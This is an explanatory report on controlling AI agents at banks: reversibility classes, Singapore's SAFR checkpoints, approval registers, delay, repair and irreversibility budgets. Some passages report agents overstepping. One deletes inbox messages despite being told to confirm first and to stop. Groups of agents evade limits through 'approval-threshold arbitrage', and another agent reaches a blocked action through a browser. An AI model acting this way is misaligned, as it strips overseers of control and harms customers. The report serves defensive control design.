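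In the US, Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Neither "You didn't meet our internal standards" nor "Your credit score was too low" is specific enough. The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to the regulation deal mainly with what counts as discrimination and leave the duty to give reasons in place.

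An agent that writes fluent letters makes it easier to break this duty without anyone noticing. It might wrongly give "too much existing debt" as the reason for a refusal, which is specific, polite and plausible, and appears on many genuine refusals. Only a comparison with the record of the decision would reveal the error. If a scoring model made the decision, the reasons in the letter have to come from the factors that model used, because a language model asked afterwards to explain the refusal can only guess.

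Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, including mechanical, electronic and clerical ones, if the lender can show that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. The lender must then correct the notice as soon as possible. A bank might claim this protection if its agent copied the wrong code from a correct record. Its claim would be much weaker if it had let the agent write reasons without access to the record, because it should have expected mistakes.

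A chat assistant can refuse a loan application that nobody at the bank knew about. If a customer describes her income and debts and asks whether she could get a loan, the assistant can give general information without the conversation counting as an application. But if it assesses her details and says the bank would turn her down, the bank has probably refused an application under the official commentary on Regulation B. The bank must then send her a proper notice, and its lending system has no record to trigger one.

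### What a bank can take back

Some notices the bank can correct alone, others need the recipient's agreement, and a few need a court:

| Who can repair it | Examples | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank alone | A refusal letter with a wrong reason, or a loan offer that the customer hasn't yet accepted | Anything the recipient did in the meantime, such as paying off the wrong debt |
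| The bank and the other party | A loan agreement both have signed at the wrong interest rate, or an acceleration in New York once the clock has started | Everything, if the other party refuses |
| A court | A mortgage release recorded by mistake, or a signed contract that misstates what both sides had agreed | The rights of anyone who innocently relied on the record, such as a later buyer of the house |

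A bank that corrects a notice in the second group without asking may commit a new breach. In 2017 a software fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a customer's automated trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. The court rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were an obvious mistake. The programs had traded with each other as designed, so the court looked at what the customer's programmer had known when he wrote the code, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake.

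A mistaken notice can also become harder to correct as time passes. At first, JPMorgan could probably have fixed the GM error alone. The $1.5 billion loan agreement still gave the lenders a claim on the equipment, so JPMorgan could have filed a new UCC-1 for a small fee. The new filing would have ranked behind any other lender that had filed in the meantime. US bankruptcy law can undo protection that a lender obtains in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, so JPMorgan had until about the beginning of March 2009, four months after the mistake, to refile. GM kept paying the loan on time during those months, so the lenders had no reason to check their security.

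## How actions can be tiered without relying on amount

The form that released the security on JPMorgan's $1.5 billion loan had no field for an amount, so a dollar limit couldn't have stopped the release. Of three proposals from 2026, one sorts agents' actions by kind, another sorts them by how hard they are to undo, and the third checks each action against the bank's rules just before it happens. None of them ranks non-monetary actions well by itself, but a bank can combine them into a register that ranks these actions reasonably well.

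### Twelve kinds of action

In their working draft of September 2026, Hsu and colleagues divide what agents do into twelve action classes:

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up transactions, open case files | Not rated |
| 2. Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not rated |
| 3. Draft for a person | Memos, emails, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Fully reversible |
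| 5. Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible |
| 6. Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish something | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Transact within limits | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| 9. Move funds | Release a wire, settle a trade | Irreversible |
| 10. File with regulators | Suspicious activity reports, returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
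| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| 12. Delegate | Create other agents, pass on credentials | Amplifies the agent's powers |

For each agent, the bank lists the permitted and prohibited classes. An examiner can then compare both lists with the agent's actual permissions. The bank also records six other features of the agent, which Hsu and colleagues call modifiers. These include the sensitivity of the data it can reach and the range of people it affects. A read-only agent uses the mildest class, but access to sensitive data can make it much riskier than the class suggests.

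The class numbers don't rank actions by harm. Blocking a card has a higher number than notifying a customer but is easier to reverse, so a bank that required approval for everything from class 7 upwards would delay urgent card blocks. The table rates moving funds as irreversible, but a bank can usually reverse a transfer between two accounts of the same customer.

Classifying agents separately can also hide what they do together. One agent might retrieve a customer's data, a second prepare a transaction, and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues propose that the bank classify and test the group's combined action.

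### Five degrees of reversibility

In their November preprint, Waghmare and Sufi use only five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent. Their registry classifies 536 tools from 20 collections that agents can connect to.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can write back the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
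| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. This includes changes to access or availability | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone | 115 |

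The same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its inputs. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put each tool in the class that fits the broadest thing it can do, then write rules that lower the class for narrower requests. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first one that fits. If an input is missing or no rule fits, the tool keeps its original class. A tool with no record counts as irreversible unless trusted information from its developer supports a lower class. A missing input therefore leads to more caution, whereas the shortcut described earlier treated a missing amount as zero and let the action through.

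A rule that lowers an action's class has to describe exactly what is safe. For example, checking that a database command begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't enough, because the command can also call a function that changes data.

A bank can sometimes lower an action's class by saving the earlier state before the agent acts. The original class applies unless the software confirms that the save worked. A saved copy can't justify a lower class for automatic steps that follow the change. If an agent marks a payment as late, for example, a saved copy of "paid" would be enough only until the monthly job sends the mark to the credit bureaus.

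No rule of this kind can lower the class of a disclosure. That makes sense for a home address sent to a violent former partner, but a text telling a customer that her new card has arrived gets the same class, because it also delivers content to someone outside the bank. Waghmare and Sufi accept that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity. A bank that used their classes alone would have to approve almost every message to a customer.

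### Checking each action just before it happens

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) is a July 2026 white paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and industry partners. It proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. The checkpoint has four parts, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026):

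- Agent identity matches the proposed action to a registered agent.
- The controls repository holds the bank's rules, drawn from its own policies, regulation, product terms and customers' instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses an outcome.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

The engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it. An observed action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore.

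Suppose an agent wants to mark a payment as late. It submits a record of what it intends to do, its reason, and its evidence, in this case a search that found no payment. The engine confirms that the agent is registered and retrieves the bank's rules on payment statuses. One of those rules might escalate the mark if the holding account contains an unmatched payment of the same size. Without that rule, the mark could go through with a complete audit record. The rule must also check the holding account directly, because the evidence in the record comes from the agent that failed to find the payment.

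Not all four outcomes suit every action. Observing works for a late mark that is still inside the bank, since someone can correct it before the monthly file goes out. Observing would be useless for an email containing a home address, because the recipient would have the address before anyone looked at the flag.

SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate future ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped supervision. That forecast is plausible. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has since released open-source software that implements SAFR for firms to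 experiment with.

The uses Rajah & Tann Asia lists for SAFR are payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and preparing material for clients. These uses offer little evidence of how well SAFR would handle a credit bureau entry or an account closure.

### A simpler grid, and what the official documents add

Many practitioners use a grid of reversibility against impact:

| | Low impact | High impact |
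|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The agent acts | The agent acts and a person checks afterwards |
| Hard to undo | The agent acts within fixed limits | A person approves first |

The grid is easy to explain, and including impact solves the problem of the text about the new card. But a team that works only in the loan system could honestly rate a late-payment mark as easy to undo and low impact. To rate it properly, the team needs to know who else will see the mark, who will suffer if it is wrong and when anyone will notice.

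A grid can also understate harm that is spread across many customers. Suppose a bank sets the line between low and high impact at £1,000 of harm per customer. An error that costs one person £5,000 counts as high impact, while an error that costs 50,000 people £200 each counts as low, although it does £10 million of harm in total.

Under MAS's proposed *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Unlike SAFR, these guidelines are meant to set supervisory expectations. They would cover agents, but a rating for a whole use of AI doesn't separate the harmless actions within it from the dangerous ones. In November 2026 the head of MAS said that an agent with more discretion and impact needs stronger controls, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t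 give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. He was speaking mainly about customers' agents, but the principle applies equally to a bank's own.

SAFR builds on Project MindForge, which MAS launched in 2023 to improve how financial firms manage AI risk, as Mondo Visione explains. The project's AI risk management toolkit came out in March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026). Four days later, Singapore's banking association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Charltons Quantum describe MindForge as a classification of risks and SAFR as an attempt to work out what stops a forbidden action.

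Singapore's IMDA has a separate framework for agentic AI. It distinguishes agents from generative AI by their ability to take actions, and treats people who interact with agents separately from those who build them into their work. The Financial Stability Board has consulted on sound practices for AI in finance and asked whether they are flexible enough for newer types of AI. A bank that followed all this advice would still have to decide whether a late mark needs more scrutiny than a £50,000 transfer.

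### What named banks say they do

Banks' own accounts mostly describe the tasks they give to agents. DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning work around agents in areas such as wealth advice, customer onboarding and compliance, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. DBS also uses AI models and agents to draft suspicious transaction reports and to sort corporate customers into money-laundering risk categories, according to The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*. OCBC took part in SAFR's case studies, along with Ant Financial, Visa and Mastercard. In the US, BNY has a dedicated process for approving employee-built agents for release, according to Hsu and colleagues.

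None of these accounts includes the bank's own table of which agent actions need approval, so readers cannot tell how closely any bank follows the published schemes.

The DBS example also shows why the task alone isn't enough to judge risk. If another program automatically restricted every customer the agent sorted into the highest risk category, the agent would in effect be executing, like the one whose proposals a nightly job sends out. Yet the sorting itself sounds like a recommendation, which Hsu and colleagues rate as fully reversible. The reports don't indicate that DBS restricts customers automatically.

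### A register of eight actions

A bank can combine these ideas in a register, which lists each action with its likely consequences and the approval it needs. The following version is illustrative. It has four tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A mistake would do little harm, or the bank can restore the earlier state before anyone outside relies on the change | Act and keep a log |
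| Act, then check | The bank can make up for a mistake by itself, at a cost it can cap in advance | Act at once, with a check by a person afterwards |
| Approve first | Putting a mistake right needs help from outside the bank or leaves the customer with work to do | Propose the action and wait |
| Person acts | A mistake could do serious harm that nobody can undo | Prepare the action but not carry it out |

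An action moves up one tier if the people harmed would probably not notice within a month, or if a single decision affects more than 100 people. An urgent action can move down from "approve first" to "act, then check" if it ends by itself within a day.

| Action | Amount | Recovery route | Who bears the harm | Time to discovery | People affected | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a late mark but hold it out of the bureau file | None | Write the old status back | Nobody yet | Days, after a reminder letter | One | Act |
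| Move money between a customer's own accounts | £50,000 | Move it back and refund any fees or lost interest | The customer, then the bank | The same day | One | Act, then check |
| Freeze an account with no end date | None | Lift the freeze, then sort out missed payments with landlords and employers | The customer | Hours or days | One household | Approve first |
| Close an account | None | Open a new one, to which the customer must move wages and bills | The customer | Days, by letter | One household | Approve first |
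| Send a late mark to the bureaus without warning the customer | None | Ask the bureaus to correct it, though lenders keep old reports | The customer | Possibly years | One | Person acts |
| Close a money-laundering alert | None | Reopen it, though the money and evidence may be gone | Victims of crime, and the bank | Possibly never | Unknown | Person acts |
| Email a statement to an address that isn't on file | None | None | The customer | Weeks, or never | Everyone named on the account | Person acts |
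| File a release of collateral | None | File a new claim, which ranks behind newer ones | The bank and its fellow lenders | About seven months in the GM case | Every lender on the loan | Person acts |

The approval matrix described earlier would send only the £50,000 transfer to a manager. If its code treated a missing amount as zero, the agent could take the other seven actions without approval. The register puts the transfer in one of its two lowest tiers, because the customer can see the mistake on her phone that day and the bank can fix it.

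A late mark ranks above closing an account, even though a closure usually does more immediate harm. This is because the customer knows about the closure and can complain, whereas the late mark may stay hidden until she applies for a loan. If the bank wrote to her two weeks before sending the mark, she would probably notice a mistake within days, and the mark would drop to "approve first". A bank can therefore lower an action's tier by changing how it carries out the action.

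The thresholds of a month and 100 people are as arbitrary as a £1,000 limit, but they measure something relevant to the harm, and a bank could adjust them as it learned from mistakes. The bank should also count people across the whole batch. An agent that marks 1,000 customers late in 1,000 separate tool calls affects only one person per call, so a per-call limit would never apply. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the range of people affected for the agent as a whole.

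### When a card block becomes a freeze

Suppose the bank's agent has one tool for restricting access to an account. The tool has two arguments: what to restrict and when the restriction ends. Following the approach of Waghmare and Sufi, the bank starts with the broadest thing the tool can do, which is to freeze the whole account with no end date. The tool therefore begins at "approve first", and written rules can lower the tier:

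| Requested restriction | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card only, ending in one hour | Act, then check | The card starts working again by itself, and the bank can cap what it pays for failed purchases |
| Card only, with no end time | Approve first | The rule requires an end time, so the original tier applies |
| All outgoing payments, ending in 24 hours | Act, then check | Waiting could let a thief empty the account, and the freeze ends by itself |
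| Whole account, with no end date | Approve first | Missed bills and returned wages need help from outside the bank |
| Card only for one hour, the third time that day | Approve first | Repeated short blocks are becoming a long one |

Applying the last row requires information that isn't in the request. An agent could keep a card blocked for a week by renewing a one-hour block, and a rule based only on the request's arguments would treat each renewal as a new one-hour block. The software therefore has to check the account's recent history.

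If the tool took a duration, an agent might enter "60" to mean minutes in a field measured in days. Using an end time instead makes that mistake easier to catch with the rule.

Actions at opposite ends of the table can also be used together. An agent that suspects fraud can block the card for an hour and use that time to ask a person whether to freeze the account. This works only if somebody can answer within the hour. A card block also leaves online transfers open, so an agent that suspects someone has stolen a customer's password should stop outgoing payments as well.

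The published classes don't make these distinctions by themselves. Hsu and colleagues put placing a hold and blocking a card in the same class, regardless of how long either lasts. Waghmare and Sufi's fourth class covers changes to availability, so a literal reading would require approval even for a one-hour block on a card that a thief is using. Their scheme lets the bank lower that class if it records a reason.

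### Applying the published classes to the register

The register gives both sets of classes a practical test. The ratings below are one plausible reading of each scheme:

| Action | Hsu and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Late mark held inside the bank | Reversible | Restorable, if the old status is saved |
| £50,000 between a customer's own accounts | Irreversible | Compensable |
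| Freeze with no end date | Partially reversible | Hard to recover |
| Account closure | Semi-reversible or irreversible | Hard to recover |
| Late mark sent to the bureaus | Reversible or hard to reverse | Irreversible |
| Closed money-laundering alert | Semi-reversible | Restorable or irreversible |
| Statement sent to a new address | Hard to reverse | Irreversible |
| Release of collateral | Hard to reverse, or irreversible with legal effect | Hard to recover |

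Hsu and colleagues don't include credit bureau data or account closure among their examples, so each bank would have to choose a class for them, and two banks with identical agents could reasonably choose differently. Setting a payment status writes to an internal record, which counts as reversible. But if a scheduled job then sends that status to the bureaus, external communication is the better class. Account closure might count as committing an internal change or as altering someone's access.

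The scheme's examples of semi-reversible actions include "close a case." That label fits a customer service case about a lost card, which a clerk can reopen. It fits a money-laundering alert badly, because closing the alert may end the only inquiry into a fraud. The scheme's example of an alert agent avoids this problem by banning the agent from closing cases, which suggests that the semi-reversible label isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

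They expect borderline cases like these to take up committee time. They also sensibly propose testing whether different reviewers classify the same agents the same way. For now the twelve classes are a proposed vocabulary, with no published results on whether reviewers agree.

Waghmare and Sufi classify any disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, so their classes work better for the bureau entry. The alert is still hard to classify, because a bank can restore its status but nobody can restore a lost chance to stop a fraud. A bank has to decide which effects count before it asks anyone to choose a class.

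### Why two disappointing figures aren't error rates

Waghmare and Sufi have at least tested their labels, and two of the results look bad. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry and rated 148, leaving two aside for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

About 51% of the registry's labels matched the ratings, but the registry's accuracy can't be measured without knowing the right answers. The registry's labels were drafts prepared with AI assistance. An AI system also proposed 139 of the ratings, and Sufi approved those in batches. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. It rated a browser search tool as having no effect and overlooked an option to save the results in a file. A match could therefore mean that both labels were right or that both made the same mistake.

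The sample also wasn't typical of the registry, because it included every tool labelled restorable or compensable but only about a tenth of those labelled as having no effect. Even if all of Sufi's ratings were correct, the 51% wouldn't apply to the other tools.

How they disagreed is more useful to a bank. The registry labelled 31 tools in the sample restorable, but Sufi gave that rating only twice. An agent can use tools in this class to change something without asking, so an overly generous label does the most damage here. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Bank staff could easily disagree about a late mark for the same reasons.

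The other result compares the registry's labels with information from the tools' developers. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes with a fixed formula. The resulting class differed from the registry's label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

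This isn't an error rate either, since the hints or the registry may be wrong, or the formula may lose information. The formula cannot produce the class "compensable", so all 13 tools with that label had to count as differences, however good the developers' hints were.

The more practical figure is the 61 tools for which the choice of source would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. With the hints, the agent could freely use 20 tools that need approval under the registry, and would have to ask about 41 that don't. A bank buying software with such labels would want to review those 61 first.

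A label can also be correct only in some cases. The registry lists saving a change in Git, a program for tracking versions of files, as restorable. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented undo command worked in ordinary cases but lost information if someone was partway through merging two versions, so the label needs a condition.

### Would everything need approval?

A bank manager might worry that staff would spend their days approving actions, since four of the register's eight are in the top tier. The published figures give some support to this worry. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software prompts for approval of tools in the three strictest classes, which include 172 of the 536 tools, or about a third. In the replay described earlier, their guard would have prompted for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run.

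Those figures don't show how many requests a bank would get, because an agent may read records hundreds of times for every account it closes. The register also deliberately includes difficult actions. The best way to judge the workload is to count how often each action happens and then see which cases involve judgement.

Suppose a lender has 4,000 newly late loans a month. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take a person about 667 hours. But in 3,700 cases, the borrower has paid nothing, has no hardship plan or open dispute, and has no unmatched payment of a similar size in the holding account. The lender's ordinary software can report those as it does today. A person needs to review the other 300, which takes 50 hours. The borrower described at the start, who mistyped a reference number, would be among the 300 because her payment was in the holding account.

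Ordinary software has to do this sorting, because if the agent decided which cases were simple, a mistake in its judgement would also remove the case from review. There will still be some errors among the 3,700, for example if a hardship letter never reached the right file. Warning customers before the marks go out would catch some of these errors.

A bank can also limit what the agent's tools can do. For example, a bank sends thousands of statements a day, too many for staff to approve each one. If the agent's tool lets it enter the email address, any statement could go to the wrong person. The bank might reasonably let the agent act alone if the tool always uses the address on file, because the agent can then only send customers their own statements. That protection fails if the address on file is out of date, as it was for the woman whose bank had updated only one of her accounts.

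For actions in the middle of the register, a bank can use the earlier review calculation to decide whether a check is worthwhile. It could also set a budget in advance, measured in people affected instead of pounds. For instance, an agent might be allowed to impose 50 one-hour card blocks a day and need approval for any more.

The objection is hardest to answer for money-laundering alerts. The bank described earlier would have its agent close 8,000 alerts a month. At six minutes each, analysts would need 800 hours to close them, which is the work of about five people. Fixed rules could close some of them, such as exact duplicates of an alert that an analyst has already reviewed. Closing the rest means deciding that unusual activity is innocent. If the bank leaves those decisions to its analysts, the agent will save much less time than the bank probably hoped.

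## Controls before and after the action

A bank can require a person's approval to stop a bad account closure or a misdirected statement, but this is among the most expensive controls. It can also limit what its agent is able to request, or intervene after a request but before it takes effect. The bank has to repair any errors that these controls miss.

### Before the agent acts

The most reliable control is not to give the agent a tool for the action. An agent with no tool for releasing collateral can't release any, even if it misreads a file. This suits actions that are rare and very hard to undo, such as collateral releases and reports to the authorities, because the bank loses little by having a person do them. The control fails when the agent can do the same thing with another tool. For example, an agent with no filing tool may still have a web browser, which it can use to fill in the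 registry's online form.

Telling the agent not to do something is a much weaker control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

The block therefore belongs in software that the agent can't change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tests such a design by assuming that the agent has already gone wrong. The test skips the language model and sends harmful tool calls straight to the software that would carry them out. On its default settings, the software blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, with no false alarms. Fokou designed both the software and the test, so the percentage is weak evidence of how a bank's systems would perform, but a bank could easily copy the method with its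 own list of forbidden actions.

Letting the agent draft letters but not send them suits refusals and demands for repayment, where writing takes most of the time. This control fails when a person sends the draft without reading it, or when the draft contains an invented fact that looks like the true ones. The bank can reduce that risk by requiring the person to choose the reason for a refusal from the decision record before seeing the draft.

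A second approver suits account closures and open-ended freezes. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. If the second person sees only the agent's summary and the first person's approval, the combined rate may stay close to 70%. It could fall below that, since each may assume the other has read the file.

A bank can cap the number of customers an agent affects as well as the amount of money. An agent might be allowed to refund up to £1,000 at a time and to change the records of 100 customers a day. The customer cap suits bulk work such as changes to payment statuses and fraud blocks. It has to count customers rather than tool calls, because a single call can upload a file of 10,000 accounts. It doesn't stop an agent from sending one customer's address to the wrong person, and several agents acting together can get round it. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues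 warn in a Deloitte article that a group of agents could learn "approval-threshold arbitrage", in which every step stays within the rules but the combined result evades them.

### Between the request and its effect

Once an agent has taken a step that the bank can compensate for but not undo, the bank cannot avoid the burden of compensating. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states this as a formal principle and concludes that the only way to reduce this burden is to change the tools or the workflow, for example by delaying the irreversible steps. Banks already have points where they can delay such steps, because many of their actions wait in a queue before they take effect outside the bank.

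A bank can hold the monthly credit bureau file for a few days before sending it. For example, it could prepare the file on the 1st, have software compare it with last month's, and send it on the 5th. If the number of newly late loans jumps from its usual 4,000 to 9,000, somebody should find out why before the file goes out. A hold like this can catch faults that affect many accounts at once, but it will miss a single plausible error, such as a late mark on a customer with a hardship plan. It also achieves nothing if nobody looks at the file during those four days.

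For suspected fraud, the equivalent is to freeze the account temporarily instead of closing it. A thief can wait out the freeze, though. If a 24-hour freeze ends at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the thief may act while the fraud team is off duty. The bank could time freezes to end during working hours, but an innocent customer would then be locked out for longer.

Delay also suits closure letters, demands for repayment and emailed statements. The bank can hold each email for half an hour while separate software checks the recipient and template against the customer's file. This is a bad idea for fraud warnings, which customers need at once, and it can cause a missed deadline if a notice is already nearly late. Cancelling a message may also leave related changes in the bank's records. If the agent has already marked the loan as "accelerated", the next automatic letter may repeat the cancelled demand.

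### After a mistake

If an agent overwrites a customer's postal address, the bank could mail her statement to a stranger that night. The bank can restore the old address from a backup in seconds, but that doesn't bring the statement back.

Fokou's software saves a copy before a destructive change so that it can roll the change back, but the copy covers only files and databases that the software controls. Restoring it can't recall an email or reverse a change in another company's system. A restore can even make a mistake harder to repair. If the bank restores the correct address without recording the wrong one, staff no longer know which house to ask for a letter sent there.

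The repair then has several parts:

| Step | Actions it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the recipients | Bureau entries, fraud-database entries, misdirected statements | The bank can't find out who has read a suspicious activity report, or whom a stranger has told |
| Correct every copy | Late marks, addresses, fraud flags | One forgotten copy puts the error back |
| Compensate | Late fees, failed payments, wasted applications | Money can't make an address secret again, and the bank pays only the customers it finds |
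| Let the customer challenge it | Closures, freezes, late marks, credit refusals | Customers can't challenge what they don't know about |

A bank can trace where information went only if it has logged from the start what it sent, when and to whom. The log covers only direct recipients, so the bank knows which bureaus received a late-payment mark but not which lenders bought the credit report. In the US, if a bureau deletes an entry after a dispute, the customer can ask the bureau to notify lenders she names that received her report in the past six months.

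Some AI agents keep notes between sessions, and those notes can hold another copy of an error. For example, an agent may have wrongly noted that a customer pays late. If staff correct the loan system and the credit bureaus' records but not the note, the agent may still treat her as a late payer in its next letter. The bank needs a list of every place the agent can write, including the agent's own notes.

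The bank should compensate affected customers without waiting for them to complain. If a new file format caused the agent to wrongly mark one payment as late, the bank can search the agent's log for every account the agent handled on the same basis. This works only if the log records the evidence the agent used as well as the result.

Public descriptions of AI agents include little about repair or complaints. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and technical documents. How agents use tools was clear in 40 of them and monitoring records were clear in 37, but recovery was clear in only two and a way to challenge an action in only one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and checked only public material, so banks may have better arrangements that they don't publish. Still, a bank that builds an agent from published designs will have to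 work out most of its complaints process itself. A sensible minimum is to put a reference number in every letter so that a human reviewer can find the tool call and the evidence behind it.

### The case for prevention

Nagaraj and Lee argue that for some harms, no amount of detection and repair is enough. In their proof, an agent handles customer sessions, and the bank's three controls are review, rollback and prevention. Prevention means making a share of the irreversible actions impossible for the agent.

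The bank sets its tolerance, B, as a limit on the average loss in its worst sessions. If it looks at the worst 1%, the tail level τ is 99%. Let θ be the smallest loss that an irreversible disaster causes, and p the chance of one in a session under the worst attack the bank plans for. Without prevention, review and rollback can't meet the tolerance if

θ × min{1, p / (1 − τ)} > B

In the paper's example, a disaster costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions, while the tolerance for the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is $2,500. Disasters make up about 59% of that worst 1%, so even if every other loss fell to zero, the average would be at least $29,700, almost twelve times the tolerance. More review or better backups would reduce the other losses but not the losses from disasters. The cheapest acceptable design in the paper's model makes about 99% of the disastrous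 actions impossible.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Losses add up, and the controls shrink each one by a fixed proportion.
2. With enough review or rollback, the recoverable losses shrink towards zero.
3. Review and rollback have no effect on irreversible losses, which only prevention reduces.
4. The bank measures risk by the average of its worst cases, across a limited list of attacks.

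The conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible loss. Rollback can't undo such a loss by definition, but whether review can stop one depends on when the review happens. A person who reads an email before it is sent can stop it, while a fraud team that reads the log the next day can't. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and say that if review stops a share q of the disasters, the bound shrinks to (1 − q) of its former size and review can partly replace prevention.

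By their own figures, reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of disasters to reduce the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to $2,500. Most disasters in their simulation cost well over $50,000, so that average was about $148,000. Reviewers who stopped 70% of disasters would leave it at about $44,000. In a more realistic simulation, where reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they looked at but had limited time, about 660 irreversible disasters still occurred in a million sessions. The argument therefore holds without its strongest assumption, but it no longer follows from logic alone. It depends on the numbers, which are all illustrative.

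The result also depends on what share of the worst sessions the bank considers. If the same $50,000 disaster happened in one session in 100,000, the formula would give a bound of only $50 over the worst 1% of sessions, and the theorem would no longer require prevention. Over the worst one in 100,000, the bound would be $50,000 again. A bank could therefore avoid the requirement by choosing a convenient percentage. For harms such as leaking a domestic abuse victim's address, it would be more honest for the bank to decide directly which actions it will never leave to an agent.

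Nagaraj and Lee advise designers that if an action is irreversible and could exceed the bank's tolerance, the agent should not have permission to take it, or the action should go through a separate route with its own authorisation. A person on that route can still make the mistake, as the lawyers in the General Motors lien case did. Prevention removes the agent's speed and volume, so it helps much more against bulk errors than against a single disastrous form.

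### A budget for actions that can't be undone

Many irreversible actions are too small and frequent to ban. One wrong letter to an address on file does little harm, but ten thousand would be a scandal. Limits on individual agents don't prevent this, because the agents can all act on the same bad data at once.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. A price alert prompts all the agents to buy. Every order passes its own check, but the group exceeds the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, it reaches 48 times the limit.

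The proposed remedy is a shared account of risk, which works like this:

1. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agent looks up its type and gives it a price. The price is a pessimistic estimate of the loss that would remain after any repair.
2. The software adds the price to what the agent, its workflow and the whole company have already used. If all three totals stay within their budgets, it reserves the amount.
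3. When the action goes through, the reservation becomes spending. If somebody cancels the action, the amount returns to the budget.
4. If a total would exceed its budget, the software refuses the action or sends it to a person, whose approvals draw on a separate allowance.

With this budget, no run exceeded the limit. With a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit, losses went slightly over the limit when the breaker detected them immediately and reached 2.2 times the limit when it detected them late. A circuit breaker would be almost useless against a late mark that a customer discovers two years later.

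A bank could set such a budget as a number of affected customers. Suppose ten fraud agents can each block payments on 50 accounts a day, and the bank's phone team can help 200 locked-out customers a day. If a faulty data feed makes every customer look suspicious, the agents will block 500 accounts without any of them exceeding its own limit. A shared budget of 200 would stop them at the number of customers the phone team can help that day.

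The budget would also stop them during a real wave of fraud, when a thief might be emptying the 201st account. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. The bank therefore needs someone on hand who can quickly approve more blocks.

Setting the prices is harder. Mohammadi's software guarantees only that the prices add up to no more than the budget, so the real loss can still exceed the budget if the prices are too low. A late mark might need a low price when errors are scattered and a high one when a single fault causes thousands of them. Mohammadi suggests raising the price as similar actions cluster, but describes reliable pricing as an open problem.

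A budget also can't replace a ban. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Each tool call gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for a person's permission when its total reaches a cap. In the paper's example, each of eight drones has a cap of 5 and the group has a cap of 25. The group cap is useful because the individual caps add up to 40, but one drone could still take five of the most irreversible actions before it had to pause. A bank would not want an agent to release the collateral on five loans before asking a person.

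### Five levels of autonomy

Human approval remains the usual control for anything the bank neither bans nor leaves to the agent. How much it protects customers depends on what the approver does, which is why Hsu and colleagues make behaviour part of their scale of autonomy:

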